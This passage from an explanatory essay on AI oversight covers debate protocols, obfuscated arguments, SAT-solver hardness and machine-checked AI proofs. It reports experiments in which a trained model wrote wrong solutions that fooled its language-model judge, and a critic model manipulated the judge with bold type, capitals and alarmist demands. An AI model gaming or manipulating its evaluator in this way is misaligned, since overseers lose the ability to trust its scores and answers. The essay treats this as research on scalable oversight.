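Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways of knowing something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate is designed to verify step-by-step reasoning. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may know that one approach will turn out messy and another clean, yet have no argument for this that a layperson could check. The physicist could build a checkable argument out of simpler concepts, but it might be so different from the original thinking that intuition would no longer help to find errors in it.

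*Imitative generalisation*, also called learning the prior, aims at this second kind of knowledge. It searches for a written guide to the subject rather than a reason for each verdict. The guide should seem plausible to people and let them predict the known answers in the training data. People then use the guide to judge some new cases, and a model learns to imitate those judgments. For dog photographs, the guide might describe how to recognise each breed. An overseer would examine the guide once instead of searching again for every photograph. But a guide that captured everything a large network has learned could be too long for anyone to read, and people would then need amplification or debate to use it.

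### When the debaters share a heuristic that the judge lacks

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* builds learned heuristics into the theory of debate. In theoretical computer science, an *oracle* is a source that answers a question in one step without showing how. One oracle in the model represents human judgment, and another represents the AIs' quick heuristics. The AI oracle can answer more questions than the human one, but it can also answer "I don't know". People can replace each of its answers with a longer series of human steps.

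Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which relies on the AI oracle, and replacing one oracle answer takes 1,000 human steps. Replacing every answer would take a million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice writes out the 1,000 short steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. A third stage of the same kind would bring the total to 3,000 steps, compared with a billion for the full human version.

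This works if Bob can tell which step is wrong. But suppose the AI oracle returns "I don't know" for all 1,000 questions, and Alice makes up answers, exactly one of which is false. Bob would have to expand every step to be sure of finding the false one, which again takes a million steps. Shared heuristics reduce the computation debate needs only where they also help the honest debater locate errors.

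Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob expose this kind of bluff. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. Bob knows the answer, so a false reply would show that Alice can't solve such problems. But Alice could admit that she doesn't know, and the judge would need a reason to think that the two problems are equally hard. For some problems, such as finding an input that makes a cryptographic function output all zeros, Bob can't even create an example with a known solution.

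### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
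2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim where Bob's estimate seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains points for correctly predicting how Bob's new estimate will differ from the previous one, and loses points for predicting incorrectly. In the last round, the human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate.

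Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true while saying that they are certainly not all true. If people judge the subclaims directly and Alice says that one of Bob's estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise. On average, she gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

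The same strategy could defeat correct arguments, since Bob can spread doubt over many true subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. The table gives the smallest ρ for three arguments that each rest on 99 studies.

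| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | about 4 |
| A majority of studies support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| Every study must support the claim, and all 99 do | 1 | 99 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does better by being right more often, and a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable argument.

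The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. The size of that strategy is proportional to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice makes a few subclaims at a time.

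The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed.

### Barnes's reservations

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. She praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading, and she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol keeps the judge safe by rejecting arguments that might be obfuscated, but she had always been concerned with how to recognise the honest arguments among them. In her view, the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

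Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a short or stable argument. Her own debaters might have done better by drawing on several independent lines of evidence. The second was that a better protocol might recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians often can in a proof.

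Irving agreed with her. He wanted more experiments with human participants and data sets designed to provoke obfuscation, because he thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also worked on debate, asked whether a safeguard against false arguments wasn't already significant news for most people. Barnes replied that anyone can get that safeguard by ignoring all arguments that might be obfuscated.

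### Stability sets the price of a debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can win at once by showing that ρ for this division is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

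Bob doesn't need to know where Alice's error is, because he can pick one of her answers at random. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim and most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so a random pick from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of being false. In general, the chance of finding an error is at least 1/ρ per round and 1/ρᵈ over d rounds, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times almost certainly exposes a wrong answer. This guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

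With five rounds and 99 subclaims per round, the full tree has 9.5 billion endings. If two-thirds of the subclaims support the conclusion at every step, one debate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a false answer. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 99 and debate saves nothing compared with the full tree.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and has no access to how they reach their answers. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, assuming that all the questions at the ends of the tree are different. For a fixed ρ above 1, the number of judgments therefore still grows exponentially with depth, but stability lowers the growth factor per level from the number of subclaims to ρ. In the usual theoretical setting, depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the number of judgments is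 polynomial in that size.

An argument that can survive some errors may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AIs will always have equal abilities and that one will be truthful. They give protocols in which a single AI proves to a judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. In one protocol, the judge needs to check only a sample of the human judgments, provided the result stays the same when a small share of them are wrong. They also cite a proof that no single-AI protocol can work for every computation that relies on human judgment. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all.

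### Experiments with language models

Real debaters have to learn, unlike the ideal players that theory describes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first experiment in which training models to debate made judges more accurate. Earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement.

Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method for competition mathematics. In the baseline that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model proposed solutions and a language model judged them. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge scored highly. When a second model criticised each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off instead of falling. This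 higher peak closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak from training on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge using bold type, capital letters and demands that it reject a "catastrophic" mistake. In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible output. They acknowledge that this limit may also prevent some substantive criticism.

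Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the later turns of a debate contribute. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on programming, puzzles and formal mathematics. Where optimisation led the debaters to exploit a weak judge, extra rounds reduced the damage. But optimising the critic along with the proposer was not measurably better than using a fixed critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that on code, logic and mathematics, the critic's opening speech helped but further rebuttals added nothing. Most of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from a single round of criticism, whereas the theoretical savings come from following a dispute down many levels.

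In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. The protocol did not work as the theory predicts, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's guarantees, which assume ideal players, and the way gradient-based training changes a model. They don't think larger models alone would fix it.

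All these tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy, but an overseer needs debate most when the answer isn't known. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the requirements for developers to rely on debate to align highly capable AI.

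## Whether worst-case hardness shows up in ordinary problems

Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice. Most of the theorems about chess, diagnosis and deep networks describe only the hardest inputs of a given size, so hard inputs may also be rare in those problems. Researchers have studied the gap between hard and ordinary inputs most closely for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in which a condition can involve any number of yes-or-no variables.

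### Formulas with millions of variables

SAT is NP-complete, and a formula with a million variables has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible settings. Yet Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas of that size from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. The blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009) recalls a workshop where Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner who worked on hardware verification, and others said that their solvers easily handled every instance that arose naturally.

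Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, explain how the solvers work. Older ones guessed one variable at a time, worked out what each guess forced, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Solvers since the late 1990s also use *clause learning*, which records the cause of each contradiction. Suppose a formula contains the conditions "not a, or not b, or c" and "not a, or not b, or not c":

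1. The solver guesses that a is true, sets ten unrelated variables, then guesses that b is true.
2. The first condition now forces c to be true and the second forces it to be false.
3. The solver traces this conflict back to a and b, and adds a new condition, "not a, or not b".
4. It returns to its guess about a, and the new condition immediately makes b false.

Without the new condition, a solver could hit the same conflict under each of the 1,024 settings of the ten unrelated variables. Learned conditions follow from the original ones, so they never change the answer. The solver sometimes discards some of them to save memory, or restarts its guesses while keeping the learned conditions.

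Fichte and colleagues describe a contest between 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware, which showed that better algorithms had contributed more to the progress than faster computers. They also point out that adding variables to a formula can speed up the search, because the formula may then need fewer conditions. The number of possible settings is therefore a poor guide to the work involved, since ten extra variables multiply it by 1,024.

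Clause learning also makes a formula harder to divide among separate workers. A conflict that one solver finds may save another a lot of work, but only if the two keep exchanging learned conditions. Even so, one popular method splits a formula into as many as a million parts and gives each to a solver. In factored cognition, workers see little outside their own question, so they would have to exchange what they learn through the questions and answers.

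### Why the solvers succeed

Nobody has fully explained why industrial formulas are so much easier than the worst case. Singh and colleagues review several proposed explanations, none of which fits all the evidence.

| Property of the formula | Why it would help | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Small treewidth or a similar measure | The solver can deal with a few variables at a time | Many easy industrial formulas have large widths |
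| A small "backdoor", a set of variables whose values make the rest easy | The solver needs to search only the settings of that set | Industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and their size predicts solving time poorly |
| Loosely connected clusters of variables | The solver can work within one cluster at a time | Some formulas with clear clusters are hard |
| Conditions that overlap when the solver combines them | The proof may stay short | Little evidence links this to solving time |

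Part of the objection to clusters comes from *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016), which studies a method of generating random formulas with clusters like those in industrial ones. When these formulas have relatively few clusters, they almost always need exponentially long *resolution* proofs, in which each new condition follows from two earlier ones. Clause-learning solvers produce proofs of this type, so they need exponential time on those formulas.

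Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation, the *proofdoor*. To prove that a formula has no solution, a solver might work through it in chunks and keep only a summary of what it has established so far. Each summary is a list of conditions on the variables that later chunks also use. If the summaries stay short, each new condition depends on few earlier ones and each chunk is simple enough, a short proof exists. Its length is at most proportional to

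n × 3^(w + s) × k × c

Here n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks, and c is the largest number of conditions in a summary. Each new condition can depend on at most s conditions from the previous summary, and w is the chunk's pathwidth, a stricter variant of treewidth. With 1,000 variables, 100 chunks, 1,000 conditions per summary, and w and s both equal to 5, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹², compared with 10³⁰¹ possible settings of the variables.

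For some formulas about arithmetic circuits, one division into chunks forces exponentially large summaries, while another allows a short proof. Deciding whether a given division meets given limits is NP-hard. The theorem also assumes an idealised solver that makes the right guesses. Singh and colleagues have shown small proofdoors only for certain formulas about circuits, such as one stating that x + y and y + x can differ in floating-point arithmetic. Still, their result gives some support to the idea behind factored cognition, provided that someone finds a division whose parts have short summaries.

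### Random formulas and secret keys

The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas made of random conditions. As the number of conditions per variable rises past about 4.27, a random 3-SAT formula goes from almost certainly having a solution to almost certainly having none, and solving times peak near this threshold. Solving is faster below the threshold because many settings of the variables work, and well above it because most guesses soon lead to a contradiction.

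Part of this difficulty has been proved for clause learning. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that once a random formula has enough conditions per variable, it almost certainly has no solution and every resolution proof of this is exponentially long. A method that does not rely on resolution might avoid the long proofs. Random formulas also lack the structure of a circuit that designers build from parts they understand, so they may be a poor model for everyday judgments.

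Cryptography needs problems that are hard in the typical case. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but an attacker who sees only the product, such as RSA-2048, must find the factors. Users choose their keys at random, so nearly all keys must resist attack, not only the hardest ones.

Nobody has proved that the public-key systems in use have this property. An attacker can quickly check a guessed secret key against the public one, so a proof that no fast attack exists would also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers rely on experience instead. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) write that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

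The same statement announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some cryptographic systems the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public and report that the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. They withheld their methods and did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell how much easier an attack has become.

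The discovery shows that a long record of failure does not prove that a problem is hard. Much of the case that some judgments have no short explicit substitute rests on the same kind of evidence. No theorem rules out a short substitute for these judgments. People have not found one, but a stronger AI might.

### What people can judge quickly

Nobody can factor a 617-digit number at a glance, and *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (Van Rooij, 2008) attributes this to a general limit on human cognition. Because brains have finite resources, people can only have cognitive capacities that are computationally tractable. On this view, a psychological theory that credits people with solving an intractable problem must either be wrong or describe the problem too broadly.

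Van Rooij (2017), in *Tractable cognition*, sets out a definition of "tractable" as solvable in polynomial time. A looser definition allows running time to grow exponentially in some quantity that stays small in the cases people face. Quickscore meets the looser definition because its running time grows exponentially only with the number of findings present in a patient. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on categorisation, language and social reasoning, and describes several cases that meet only the looser definition.

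If the thesis is right, a person who quickly judges chess positions or diagnoses patients is solving an easier problem than the general one, and so is a medical classifier. An explicit substitute would then only need to match their performance on that easier problem.

A problem that is easy to compute can still need very long instructions, because tractability only limits how fast the computation grows with the size of the input. A judgment that consulted each of Cyc's 30 million assertions once would take a computer very little time, but it would be far too long for a person to check. Training may also have needed a great deal of computation to find the quick procedure, and an overseer without access to that procedure would have to find another.

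The methods SAT solvers use are public, and the solvers clearly exploit some regularity in industrial formulas, but after decades of work researchers have not established what it is. Knowing every step of a procedure is therefore not enough to predict when it will work. Engineers can still use the solvers because they can check each answer.

### AI-found proofs that a computer can check

A *certificate* is evidence for a claim that a simple procedure can check and that does not exist if the claim is false. If a formula has a solution, the solution is a certificate. Fichte and colleagues recall that early solvers provided no certificate when they reported that a formula had no solution, so users could only compare solvers and look for disagreements. A resolution proof can certify that no solution exists, though it may be very long.

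Mathematical proofs are certificates too, and AI systems found several important ones in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time by developing a singularity. The proof is also written in Lean, a proof-checking language. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof.

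The agents had to judge which of many possible approaches to try, and nobody had to trust those judgments. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). The paper has 166 pages, so at about 1,000 tokens a page, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 times as much text as it contains. Translating the result into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

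Until recently, people had to do that translation. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that each page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, almost 8,000 times as long as OpenAI's system took.

A related proof shows how an unproved guess can lead to a checkable argument. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy that Alpöge and Buckmaster used, with heavy AI assistance, for a fluid with no outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact solution with the same behaviour exists close to it. The proof works only if the approximation is close enough, but it does not depend on how they found the approximation.

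The first explicit version of an argument may be much longer than necessary. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, of about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the first version and about five weeks to read the second. The length of a known explicit substitute is therefore only an upper bound on the length required.

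People could know that the theorem was proved without reading either version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Computers did most of the checking for the last three, using several independently written checkers. The first depended on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement when it was added to Lean's mathematical library.

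Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If so, the Lean theorem is still proved, but the Lean check gives no assurance about the written argument. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is another worst-case result, so experts can still agree on what one short statement means.

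A checked proof may also leave people without an explanation. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can verify, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can understand and use. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a complicated proof without grasping why the theorem was true. Rubinstein's readable guide to the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can do without such a guide, but the Lean code gives little help in learning how the AI chose its approach.

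These successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI had its agents work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The result shows that a hard search can end in a proof of manageable length, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Judgments with no known certificate

A forecast comes with no proof that an overseer could check at the time. If an AI gives an event a 70% chance, even the outcome doesn't show whether 70% was right. An overseer can compare many forecasts with what happened, but chance alone will typically shift the observed rate across 100 such forecasts by about five percentage points, so distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes roughly 100 events or more. A good record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of accuracy on a new kind.

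Someone who knows both languages can often point to a single wrong word in a translation, but no comparable evidence establishes that the whole translation is faithful or that its tone suits the reader. Hansen's examples suggest that this is difficult even in mathematics, where authors try to be precise. An overseer who reads only one of the languages is worse off, and may have to rely on another model to translate the text back.

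In matters of taste, people also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Two careful readers may prefer different poems without either being mistaken. A certificate would need an agreed standard, and any standard precise enough for a program to apply might leave out what the readers cared about.

In each of these areas, people can often give short evidence of a fault but not of overall quality. Nobody has proved that certificates for quality are impossible, or that checking such judgments takes exponentially many steps. The success of AI in mathematics offers little guidance here, because mathematics has proof checkers that can reject a bad argument however persuasive it looks.

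### Four tests for a judgment

The evidence from solvers and proofs suggests four questions to ask about any judgment that someone wants to make explicit:

1. **How densely do its parts interact?** If each part affects only a few others, a person can work through them in small groups. If every part can change the meaning of every other, the number of combinations may grow exponentially.
2. **Can later steps reuse partial results?** A learned condition or a short summary can save a checker from repeating work. This fails if the summary leaves out something that matters later.
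3. **Does a short certificate exist?** If so, the checker can ignore how the AI found its answer, however long the search took.
4. **How much error is tolerable?** If small mistakes rarely change the verdict, a sample of the parts may be enough. If one mistake can reverse it, the checker may have to examine everything.

The answers have to be taken together. In the parity problem, every bit affects the result and a single error reverses it, but the calculation only has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It is therefore short, even though the problem does badly on the first and fourth tests.

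### Is this essay well written?

A teacher judging a 50-sentence essay can check spelling and most grammar one sentence at a time. Contradictions can arise between any two sentences, so checking for them means comparing 1,225 pairs. At a minute each, this would take about 20 hours, but the number of pairs grows only quadratically with the essay's length. Some qualities depend on more than pairs. For example, an ironic last line can change how a reader takes the whole essay. There are about 10¹⁵ possible groups of sentences, though most have no bearing on the essay's quality.

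Summaries help with checking an essay's argument. A checker could compare the sentences within each paragraph, summarize each paragraph in one line, and then compare the summaries. That takes 100 comparisons within paragraphs and 45 between summaries, or less than two and a half hours. But a one-line summary discards rhythm and word choice, so it is little use for judging style. A researcher could measure this loss by asking some teachers to grade the summaries and others to grade the full essays.

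Many faults in an essay have a certificate. A teacher can point out that the third paragraph contradicts the sixth, and anyone can read the two and agree. Quoting good sentences doesn't prove that an essay is well written, because a poor essay may contain good sentences too. A debate between two AIs could therefore help expose faults, but leave the judge with little basis for choosing between two essays that have none.

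The tolerable error depends on how people use the verdict. If experienced teachers often differ by half a grade, a checklist that comes within half a grade of their average is accurate enough for marking a class. A developer who used the same checklist to train a writing model would need it to be far more reliable, because training would favour any essay that scored well for the wrong reasons. Google DeepMind's mathematics model learned to exploit its judge in this way, and with essays there is no answer key for detecting the problem.
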